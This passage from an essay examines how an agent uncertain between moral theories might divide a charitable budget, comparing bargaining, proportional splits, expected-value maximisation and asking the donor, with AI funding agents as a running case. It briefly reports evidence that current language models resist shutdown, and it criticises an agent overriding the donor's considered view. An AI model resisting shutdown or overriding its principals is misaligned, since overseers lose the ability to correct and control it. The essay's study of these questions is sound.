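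Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans it is capable of deciding on now. Jenny can easily decide on both choices together, so she should bargain over them together. No one can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so she needn't bargain over one. This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it oddly implies that two people with identical beliefs and choices should act differently if one of them can hold more complicated plans in mind.

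The same problem affects trustees who divide each year's budget separately. In Lloyd's example, an agent with equal credence in two theories gets 100 units in each of two years. It can buy D or E in the first year and E or F in the second. Spending d, e and f units on D, E and F is worth 10d + 2e + f on one theory and d + 2e + 10f on the other. If each theory's representative spends half of each year's money as they like, the result is worth 750 on both theories. Spending all the first year's money on D and all the second year's on F is worth 1,100 on both. A foundation with several causes may do better to concentrate on one cause at a time if some years offer much better opportunities for one cause than for another.

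Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in their 2019 draft that bargaining was worse than at least one way of maximizing expected value. In their later version, they found it neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

### When credences change

Suppose the trustees spend 100 units in the first year, split 60/30/10 between human health, animals and wilderness, and then change their credences to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. They have another 100 units to spend, and the 60 they gave to clinics now look like a mistake.

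Under Lloyd's property rights theory, the trustees should imagine that they have always had their present credences and evidence, work out what deals the representatives would have made, and do what those deals require today. If there would have been no deals, they should split the second year's budget 20/70/10. The theory requires no compensation for the first year's mistake, so over two years clinics receive 80 units, animals 100 and wilderness 20. An agent with logarithmic utility in the total it has spent on each cause would try to correct the mistake by giving nothing more to clinics, 92.5 units to animals and 7.5 to wilderness.

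Lloyd's rule also cancels old debts between representatives. Suppose one representative lets another spend the whole first year's budget in return for the whole second year's budget, and the agent then loses all confidence in that first representative's theory. Keeping the bargain would mean spending 100 units in a way the agent no longer thinks is valuable, which Lloyd describes as being ruled by the "dead hand" of past credences.

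The rule is less clear about savings. Suppose the animals' representative saves their 30 units in the first year while the others spend theirs. If credences stay the same and the trustees divide the savings along with the next year's 100 units, the animals' representative gets 39 of the 130. They lose 21 of the 30 units they saved, so they would have done better to spend the money at once. If representatives keep their savings instead, the representative of a theory that the trustees later reject could still control a large fund. One compromise is to multiply each representative's holdings by the factor by which credence in their theory has changed, and then rescale all the holdings to keep the total the same. But this can take money from a representative even when credence in their theory hasn't changed.

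The bargaining theory also implies how much the agent should pay for research into values. Each representative is certain that their own hypothesis is true, so they expect research to confirm it. If an infallible oracle could tell the trustees which hypothesis is true, the representative of human health would expect to receive all the remaining money instead of 60 units, and so would pay up to 40 units for the answer. The other two would pay more, so all three would agree to any price up to 40. An agent maximizing expected utility with linear returns would also pay up to 40. But the representatives' reasoning is strange, since the one for wilderness would pay up to 90 units because they are certain of something the trustees are not.

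Unlike Kaczmarek and colleagues, Lloyd doesn't use the Nash solution, because some moral theories treat risk in ways that ordinary expected utility can't represent. He considers all the Pareto-optimal deals that every representative would accept. For each deal, he calculates the fraction of these deals that each representative finds no better than it, then picks the deal whose lowest fraction is highest. The method needs only rankings, and Lloyd calls it one promising option among others.

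### Worldview diversification

The best-known real example of splitting money between moral views is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, which directs the giving of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. One of its leaders, Holden Karnofsky, argued for *worldview diversification*, which means "putting significant resources behind each worldview" that the funder finds plausible.

This differs from proportional allocation. Putting significant resources behind a worldview sets a rough minimum, which a funder with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 could meet with a 40/40/20 split or a 70/20/10 split. A view with 1% credence may not count as plausible enough to get anything, whereas a proportional rule would give it 1%. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe the organization's giving as only apparently proportional and its rationale as somewhat imprecise.

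Plant thinks that bargaining can justify splitting resources where the usual theories of moral uncertainty can't. He considers a donor with 60% credence in total utilitarianism, which prioritizes preventing human extinction, and 40% credence in the view that morality is about making existing people happy, which prioritizes reducing global poverty. Under total utilitarianism, spending on poverty does some good but is hundreds of times less cost-effective than preventing extinction. Plant says that a donor who maximized expected value would give everything to preventing extinction, even with only 1% credence in total utilitarianism. If each theory instead has a representative who spends a share of the money proportional to the donor's credence in that theory, the split is 60/40.

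He also separates this reason for diversifying from diminishing returns, which could lead even someone certain of total utilitarianism to fund several causes. Diminishing returns matter more for a foundation giving billions than for Jane, whose donations are too small to change the returns. A large foundation's decision to fund several causes is therefore weak evidence that it accepts the case for bargaining between moral theories.

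A further difficulty is that Open Philanthropy's worldviews combine moral and factual positions. Two of them might disagree about how likely human extinction is, as well as how bad it would be. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend compromise only between moral theories, so the foundation would have to separate the two kinds of disagreement, bargain only over the moral one, and use a single estimate of the probability of extinction across the budget.

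## Proportional allocation as a default for AI agents uncertain about values

Suppose the trustees hand their fund to an AI agent and ask it to do as much good as it can. The agent has 100 units and the same credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in human health, animal welfare and wild landscapes. It doesn't know how fast returns diminish, and it has no opinion on whether moral theories can own shares of a budget. It needs a default for when it can't work out anything better.

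There is a good case for 60/30/10. If the causes are equally productive, the split never costs more than 10.5% of the budget for any curvature between 0.5 and 2. The agent needs no exchange rate between clinics and sanctuaries, nobody can change the split by relabelling one hypothesis as two, and an unlikely hypothesis can't take the whole budget because its stakes are enormous. But the case depends on five premises:

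- The true value hypothesis is on the agent's list.
- The agent's credences are sound.
- The agent can divide its choices, and spending for one hypothesis doesn't harm another.
- The agent may ignore how much is at stake under each hypothesis.
- The agent can't learn more before it spends.

### A true value that is missing or looks unlikely

Armstrong thinks the true hypothesis will often start at a disadvantage. People who write candidate goals for an AI system tend to write simple ones that leave out something important. If the system also favours simple hypotheses, it will give the true one less credence than cruder rivals.

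A proportional split carries this error into the budget. Suppose the agent halves a hypothesis's credence for every extra bit needed to describe it, and a full account of human welfare takes ten more bits than a crude proxy such as income. If both fit the evidence equally well, the full account gets about 0.1 of a unit out of 100, which is only slightly better than the nothing it would get from an agent with linear utility. Armstrong would prefer to raise the credence of the true hypothesis somehow. Failing that, he suggests forcing the agent to be fairer between hypotheses than their probabilities imply. Equal shares would do that, but each hypothesis's share would then depend on how finely someone divides the list.

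No split helps a value that isn't on the list at all. The agent could allow for this by giving some credence to "none of these", say 0.1, which lowers the other three to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. The plain rule then keeps back 10 units. But the reserve does good only if someone identifies the missing value while the money is still there. Write q for the credence in "none of these" and d for the chance of finding the missing value in time if there is one. With logarithmic utility, the best reserve is a fraction

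qd / (1 − q + qd)

of the budget. If the chance of discovery is one half, that is 5.3 units, and if it is one in ten, 1.1 units. The formula assumes that the reserve is otherwise wasted. If the agent can release it to the known causes once the search ends, holding it costs only the delay, and a larger reserve makes sense. The hardest part is choosing q, since the agent has to estimate how likely it is to have overlooked something it hasn't thought of.

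An agent can also guard against missing values by leaving part of the world alone. Neth considers a world that already contains some of a valuable feature that an optimizer's goal omits. If reducing that feature to its minimum would make the world worse than it is now, whatever else improved, then pursuing the goal far enough does more harm than doing nothing. This gives the fund a reason to refuse a grant that would destroy a small community's way of life to make room for a sanctuary, even though none of the three hypotheses gives that way of life any value.

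Neth also discusses the simple safeguard of stopping optimization when things start to get worse overall. This requires people only to notice whether value is rising or falling, not to measure it. With an AI agent, people must also be able to switch it off. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of that is role-play.

### Credences that are wrong

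No event settles which moral view is correct, so researchers can't score an agent's credences in moral views. They can get some idea of how far to trust those credences by scoring the agent's probabilities for ordinary events.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on questions from prediction markets. The average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy ranged from 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 to almost 40 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than a forecaster who always predicted the base rate of 40%, and only by a small margin.

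Gaps of this size could be harmless or disastrous for the fund. Suppose sound credences would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the agent is 12 points too confident in human health and splits the budget 72/21/7. With logarithmic utility, it loses the equivalent of 3% of the budget. If it is 39.5 points too confident, it gives human health 99.5 units and loses the equivalent of 77%. An average gap on market questions doesn't translate directly into an error about one moral view, but the example shows that moderate overconfidence does little damage under a proportional split, while extreme overconfidence can waste most of the budget.

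In *JockeyBench* (2026), nine newer models bet on horse races. Seven underestimated their top picks' chances of winning. But all nine overestimated the chances of the horses that the Kelly rule selected, which were those whose estimated probability of winning times payout was greater than 1. GLM-5.3-Flash gave these horses an average chance of 16.8%, and 5.2% of them won. The rule selects horses that the model rates more highly than the betting public does, so it tends to select the model's mistakes. GLM-5.3-Flash lost 56% of the money it staked and would have lost 55% with equal stakes, so the problem was its choice of bets, not the size of its stakes.

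Stake sizes do matter in other tests. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four agents mostly picked the same winners over 104 matches, but their returns ranged from −18.1% to +10.3% because they staked different amounts and gave different weight to the price. A flat 100-dollar bet on the favourite in every match would have made 1,041 dollars, while the best agent made 650. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), many models' returns fell to −100% under the Kelly criterion, because their bets were sized as if every disagreement with the market were a real advantage.

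Bettors limit the damage from estimation errors by staking a fraction of the Kelly amount. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for long series of bets, describes how the horse-racing bettor Bill Benter did this. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount for the same reason.

The fund's agent isn't exposed to the selection problem, because it gives money to every hypothesis instead of looking for ones that seem underpriced. But it can't use the remedy, fractional Kelly betting, which mixes the bettor's probabilities with the market's, because there is no market price for the claim that only animals matter. Credences from a survey of people who have thought about the question could replace the market's probabilities. However, unlike overconfident bettors, who eventually find out, the agent may never learn that it is overconfident.

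### Credences that depend on the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an agent's credence in each moral theory should vary with context. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital has time to deal with only one of two rooms. One contains an unconscious patient, and the other contains insulin that many diabetics will need if a military blockade continues. The robot's one rule, to help people in immediate danger, favours the patient. Its utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, because the robot has wrongly predicted that the blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil would lower the robot's credence in utilitarianism for the insulin room only, because its calculation is unreliable there.

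They prove that this can lead an agent to choose an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose, for illustration, that saving the insulin scores 10 on the utilitarian theory and 2 on the rule-based one, and saving the patient scores 9 and 1. Both theories favour the insulin. If the agent's credences in the two theories are 0.1 and 0.9 for the left-hand room but 0.5 and 0.5 for the right-hand room, the insulin scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and the patient scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. Szabo and Modgil accept this result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group can reverse when the groups are combined.

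It seems simpler to treat the robot's problem as uncertainty about facts. If the robot kept its credences at 0.5 and averaged over how long the blockade might last, it would never choose an option that was worse on both theories. Likewise, for the fund, an uncertain estimate of how many animals a sanctuary will save is a reason to spend the animals' 30 units differently, but it isn't evidence that animals matter less.

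### People who want to change the credences

An agent that controls money will attract people who want to influence it. Under a proportional split, each percentage point of credence a hypothesis gains brings it one more unit. If the agent instead maximizes expected utility and returns are linear, persuasion doesn't affect the allocation until it changes which option has the highest expected utility. Supporters of animal welfare would have to move slightly more than 15 points of credence from human health to animals, and they would then get all 100 units. The proportional split therefore gives more people a reason to lobby, but each of them has less to gain.

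Someone can also gain a larger share of the budget by adding hypotheses. Splitting an existing hypothesis doesn't help if its total credence stays the same. But if the agent automatically gives every new entry a credence of 0.001, someone who submits 100 variations on a theme gets about a tenth of the budget. The agent can prevent this by first assigning credence to broad families of views and then dividing each family's credence among its members.

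*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem in training language models. Developers often fit a score to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the model to maximize that score. If 50.1% of people prefer one answer and 49.9% prefer the other, the model learns to give the first answer every time. Kim and colleagues instead want the probability of each answer to match the proportion of people who like it best.

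Pairwise comparisons don't determine these proportions exactly, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. Kim and colleagues therefore take the proportion of people who prefer each option to its strongest rival as an upper limit, and rescale the limits to sum to 1. Suppose 60 people rank clinics first, then animals, then wilderness, 30 rank animals first, then wilderness, then clinics, and 10 rank wilderness first, then animals, then clinics. The limits are 0.6 for clinics, 0.4 for animals and 0.1 for wilderness, so the method gives them about 55%, 36% and 9%. With only two options, the method is exactly proportional.

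The method also limits what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. A group that makes up a fraction w of the population can't raise its favourite option above (w + 1)/2, so 30% of the people can't raise theirs above 65%. This limit is loose, but the standard methods don't guarantee any limit.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. To measure proportionality, they divided the probability of recommending each film by the proportion of people who ranked it first, and took the lowest ratio. The two standard methods scored 0, and their recommendations beat a randomly chosen film about 78% and 77% of the time. The new method scored 0.49, and its recommendations beat a random film 60% of the time. Its results were weaker when they fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. For preferences about the style of answers, proportionality rose from 0.38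 under a standard method to 0.50. For preferences about colours, it rose from 0 to only 0.09, and the share of comparisons won fell from 86% to 62%.

This work concerns real people who disagree, so a group's influence can match its size without anyone deciding who is right. The fund's agent can use it if the agent's credences are meant to represent the donors' opinions. If they are meant to represent the probability that a view is true, the number of supporters a view has is only one kind of evidence.

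### Projects that harm other values

The three causes in the running example compete for money but don't damage each other. This would change if the agent had 1% credence in an abhorrent view. Suppose hypothesis D is that animal suffering is good in itself, and the credences are 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. Suppose also that each unit spent on D causes enough suffering to cancel the work of 10 units spent on animal welfare. The proportional split gives D one unit, which cancels a third of the work done by the 30 units for animals, even though the agent thinks D is almost certainly false.

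Maximizing expected logarithmic utility with the harm included still puts 0.09 units into causing suffering, and an extra 0.91 into animal welfare to make up for it, because leaving D with nothing would have a utility of minus infinity. Trade doesn't help either. If D's imaginary representative cares only about suffering, the others have nothing to offer them. If the representative also has some harmless interest, the others would give them resources to stop, so they would gain by threatening harm on behalf of an abhorrent view.

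A defender of the default could propose restricting what each share can buy. The agent could refuse any project that does serious harm according to hypotheses with most of the credence, and give the unused money to the other hypotheses. This is a better reply than saying the agent should have no credence in D. An agent that starts with zero credence in a view can never raise it by Bayes' rule, so it should be sure before assigning zero, and it may be unable to rule out every abhorrent view in advance.

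This restriction would stop D, but it would sometimes also stop minorities with a reasonable case. Closing factory farms, for example, puts people out of work, and supporters of human health might count that as serious harm. The agent has to judge which harms are serious enough, and proportional allocation was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid such judgements.

Armstrong makes a similar point about how values interact. If an option does very well under one hypothesis about values and harms what another values, small errors in the credences lead to bad results. But if a compromise does fairly well under both, even an agent that maximizes expected utility will often choose it, so errors matter less.

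### Choices that can't be divided

Much of what AI agents do involves choosing one action rather than dividing a budget. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, were among the first to train agents for this situation. They wanted each moral theory to have influence in proportion to its credence, regardless of the scale of its scores, a principle they called proportional say.

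The agents acted in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley moves one square each turn towards a group of people. The agent can redirect it towards a bystander by standing on a switch or, in some versions, stop it by pushing a large man onto the track. Utilitarianism counts everyone who comes to harm, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes.

In the first method, Nash voting, Ecoffet and Lehman trained a separate voter for each theory. Each voter had a limited number of votes to cast for or against actions over an episode. The agent weighted the votes by the credence in each theory and took the action with the highest total. This favoured whichever theory had more credence. In one version, the agent could push the man, redirect the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Redirecting was a reasonable compromise, but apart from minor artefacts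 the agent never chose it, because each voter used all its votes on its favourite action.

The second method, variance voting, rules out strategic voting. It divides each theory's scores by how much they typically vary, multiplies them by the credence in that theory and adds up the results. Agents using it did choose the compromise when the credences were fairly close, but their choices also depended on options that neither theory favoured. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that harmed 300 people, the agent became much less likely to redirect the trolley.

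A one-off version of the choice with five people on the track shows why. Redirecting the trolley scores −1 on both theories, and doing nothing scores −5 for utilitarianism and 0 for the deontological theory. With only these options, the agent redirects the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding the Doomsday option, which scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for the deontological theory, makes the utilitarian scores vary so much that the difference between one death and five nearly disappears. The agent then needs a credence of 89% to redirect the trolley.

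A proportional split of a budget doesn't have this problem, since adding a cause that no hypothesis values doesn't change the split. The comparison suggests limiting the default to resources that an agent can divide. For single actions, proportional influence is harder to define, and both of Ecoffet and Lehman's methods have serious flaws.

### Ignoring how much is at stake

An agent that splits its resources 60/30/10 among three causes, in proportion to its credence in the values behind them, keeps that split even if an epidemic makes each unit spent on clinics save ten times as many lives. With linear utility, if the cause with 10% credence is a hundred times as productive as the other two, the split loses about 85% of the expected value of the best plan.

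The main argument for ignoring stakes is that an agent can't always trust claims about them. An AI agent that manages money will read messages from strangers. Suppose one message describes a project that would do ten million times as much good per unit as a clinic, and the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that this is right. An agent that maximizes expected value with linear returns would send the project the whole fund, while one that splits the fund in proportion to credence would send it a millionth. The proportional split also protects the fund from a developer's mistakes in setting the scale of a utility function.

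But the agent also ignores true claims about stakes. Neither a doctor's report of an epidemic nor a stranger's incredible story changes the split. It would be better to respond to stakes when the evidence is good, and the agent can do this within each hypothesis without an exchange rate between hypotheses. Suppose the fund gets 100 units in each of two years, and a unit will do three times as much for animals in the second year. Spending 30 units on animals each year does as much for them as 30 + 90 = 120 first-year units. Saving all 60 for the second year does as much as 180, and clinics and wilderness lose nothing.

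Ecoffet and Lehman found that trained voters learn to do something similar. When an episode contained one trolley problem, the outcome under Nash voting didn't depend on how many people were on the track. When it contained two, and the voters didn't know the stakes of the second in advance, they sometimes saved votes during the first if few lives were at risk. So an agent with many decisions ahead can keep shares proportional overall and still respond to the stakes of individual decisions. This doesn't help an agent with one large decision, which still faces the problem of ignoring stakes.

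### Asking before splitting

The strongest reason not to split a budget immediately is that the agent may be able to find out more. With logarithmic utility, learning which hypothesis is true is worth the entropy of the credences, which is 0.90 nats for the fund. The agent should therefore pay up to a fraction

1 − e^−H

of its budget for the answer, or 59%. It would be just as well off with 41 units and the truth as with 100 units split 60/30/10.

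This conclusion hardly depends on the curvature of the utility function, though the best split does. The next table shows how many useful units, received for certain, would be as good as the best split, and the most the agent should give up to learn which values are right.

| Curvature γ | Value of the best split | Most the agent should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 54 |
| 1 | 41 | 59 |
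| 2 | 37 | 63 |
| 5 | 35 | 65 |

An agent that knows nothing about how returns diminish can still be confident that a cheap and reliable answer is worth having.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah responded to Armstrong's defence of agents that back their favourite hypothesis by noting that it assumed the agent can't learn anything about the true reward function. If the agent can learn, which Shah thinks is necessary, it is almost always worse to optimize either the most likely reward function or the average of the candidates. Armstrong agreed that an agent in a learning process will go wrong if it ignores this. The same objection applies to splitting a budget in proportion to credences that the agent could easily improve.

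Real answers can be wrong. Suppose an adviser names the true hypothesis 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. By the formula for the value of a tip, the answer is worth 0.37 nats, so the agent should give up at most 31 units for it. If the adviser names the true hypothesis only 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, the limit falls to 11 units.

Questions also take time and attention. With the 80% adviser, a question that costs 1 unit is worth asking only if it affects at least 3.3 units of spending. The agent shouldn't email the donor about every small grant, but it should ask how to divide the fund in general, since one answer guides every later grant. In an emergency, the agent may have to act before anyone can reply, and splitting the fund by its current credences is better than waiting for an answer that would arrive too late.

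A more serious limit is that the donor may not know what is truly valuable either. A conversation can settle what the donor wants, but the donor's view of what is valuable is only one more opinion. Even then, it can matter who has the right to decide. The money came from the donor, and an agent that overrides the donor's considered view because of its own credences in moral theories is taking on an authority that no one gave it.

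Few studies have tested whether models ask for information when they should. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Only 3 tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information before making a judgement. Of the 69 papers, 66 used fixed sets of cases, usually with one response to each, which leaves the model no chance to ask. Almost all of them also pointed out the morally relevant facts, whereas the fund's agent would have to find these in ordinary grant applications.

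### Four policies for one fund

The choice of default becomes clearer with all the options in one case. The agent can spend its 100 units on clinics, sanctuaries, wilderness or the wetlands described earlier, where each unit counts as 0.6 of a unit for both animals and landscapes. It can follow any of these policies:

- Maximize expected value, assuming linear returns. The agent spends all 100 units on clinics.
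- Split proportionally. It spends 60 units on clinics, 30 on sanctuaries and 10 on wilderness.
- Split, then trade. The animals' and landscapes' representatives pool their 40 units and bargain from what they would have had on their own. With the credence-weighted Nash solution, they spend about 21 units on sanctuaries and 19 on wetlands. Clinics still get 60, because their representative has nothing to trade.
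- Hold back and ask. The agent spends 10 units on consulting the 80% adviser and on the delay this causes. It then updates its credences and splits the remaining 90 units in proportion to them.

The last policy's results depend on the adviser's answer, so the table gives averages over the possible answers. The final column gives the guaranteed number of useful units that would be as good as each policy if utility is logarithmic.

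| Policy | Useful units if A is true | If B is true | If C is true | Average, weighted by credence | Guaranteed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected value | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Split proportionally | 60 | 30 | 10 | 46 | 40.7 |
| Split, then trade | 60 | 32.5 | 11.3 | 46.9 | 42.2 |
| Hold back and ask | 71 | 58 | 34 | 63.6 | 52.8 |

Asking does best by both measures. It beats putting everything on clinics even when returns are linear, the one case where that policy should do well. An agent that knew returns were linear would do better still by asking and then giving all 90 units to the most likely hypothesis, for an average of 72.

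Trade improves slightly on the plain split and never makes any hypothesis worse off, so an agent that splits should always look for projects like the wetlands. The gain from trade depends on how many such projects exist. Here they are only moderately good, and trade gains 2.5 useful units for animals and about 1.3 for landscapes.

Whether asking is worthwhile depends on its cost and the chance of a reply. Under logarithmic utility, a simple split is better if the consultation costs more than 31 units. At a cost of 10 units, asking is still worthwhile if the chance of a reply is above about 29%. If the donor never replies, the agent loses those 10 units and splits the remaining 90 into 54, 27 and 9. An agent that expects a slow reply can also spend part of each share immediately on projects it is unlikely to regret, and hold the rest.

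The case leaves out harmful hypotheses and differences in productivity, which would make the plain split perform worse. It also leaves out strangers with extravagant claims, who would make maximizing expected value perform worse. A donor who reviews the plan could catch both kinds of problem, which is another advantage of asking.

### What researchers have built since

More recent systems combine several moral views, though not by dividing a budget. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, trained an agent on an ordinary task, then fine-tuned it on moral feedback from a language model, GPT-4o-mini. They prompted the model to judge each possible action from five perspectives: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. They used a formula to combine the five judgements into a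 reward and added a penalty to keep the agent close to its original behaviour.

In one task, a robot should cross an 8-by-8 grid to find milk, comforting crying babies on the way without waking sleeping ones. In the other, a car on a five-lane road should avoid collisions and pick up stranded grandmothers. The fine-tuned driver rescued more grandmothers than one trained on simulated human feedback, which rescued about 10 and had about 4 collisions. In the milk task, a hand-written reward did best, partly because GPT-4o-mini sometimes chose a square with a sleeping baby after explaining why it shouldn't.

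Dubey and colleagues compared their formula with a majority vote, the highest single judgement and a plain average. Theirs did best on most measures, but not on the number of lane changes. It did well partly by giving less weight to perspectives that conflict with the others. That makes sense for faulty sensors, which the formula's designer had in mind. But for moral views it is close to the opposite of proportional influence, because a minority view loses weight when it disagrees, which is the only time its weight matters.

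*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) deals with decisions that take many steps and have uncertain results, where each moral theory may need its own description of the situation. Its algorithm searches for plans and judges them by hypothetical retrospection, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of imagining looking back on a decision after each of its possible outcomes. The test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. The method could help an agent choose between indivisible plans, but it doesn't address how to divide money.

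The closest evidence on what people would want comes from Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*. They asked people in the United States to choose the best compromise among three health proposals for three equally large groups. In one question, the first proposal saved the groups 51, 1 and 1 dollars per medical visit, the second 1, 101 and 101, and the third 51 each. The second has the highest sum, 203 against 153 for the third. The third has the highest product, 132,651 against 10,201 for the second, so someone who maximizes the sum of logarithms would choose it.

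When the sum and the product favoured different proposals, 54% of answers followed the product and 17% the sum. With charts to help people compare the options, between 67% and 76% followed the product. GPT-4 also favoured the product. But when both rules supported the same proposal in these questions, GPT-4 chose it more often than chance only if the prompt described how to calculate a product, so it may not have been following either rule.

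Moore and colleagues also measured how often the rules gave different answers in existing collections of moral problems. In one collection, they differed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%, so the choice of rule may rarely matter for everyday dilemmas with only a few possible answers. It matters much more for dividing a budget, where with linear utilities maximising the sum gives a 100/0/0 split and maximising the product gives 60/30/10. Their participants were judging fairness between groups of people who would all actually be better or worse off, and they may not have the same intuitions about an agent that is unsure which of several values is correct.

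None of these experiments gave an AI agent a divisible budget and stated credences in rival values, then compared a proportional split with the alternatives. Researchers could run this test with the fund. They would choose a true hypothesis at random for each run according to the credences, hide it from the agent, and vary the curvature, the productivity of each cause and the price of a question. Some runs could include messages from people trying to raise the agent's credence in their favourite cause. The researchers would measure how often agents ask questions, how they split what remains, and how much useful spending they give up compared with an agent that knew the curvature.
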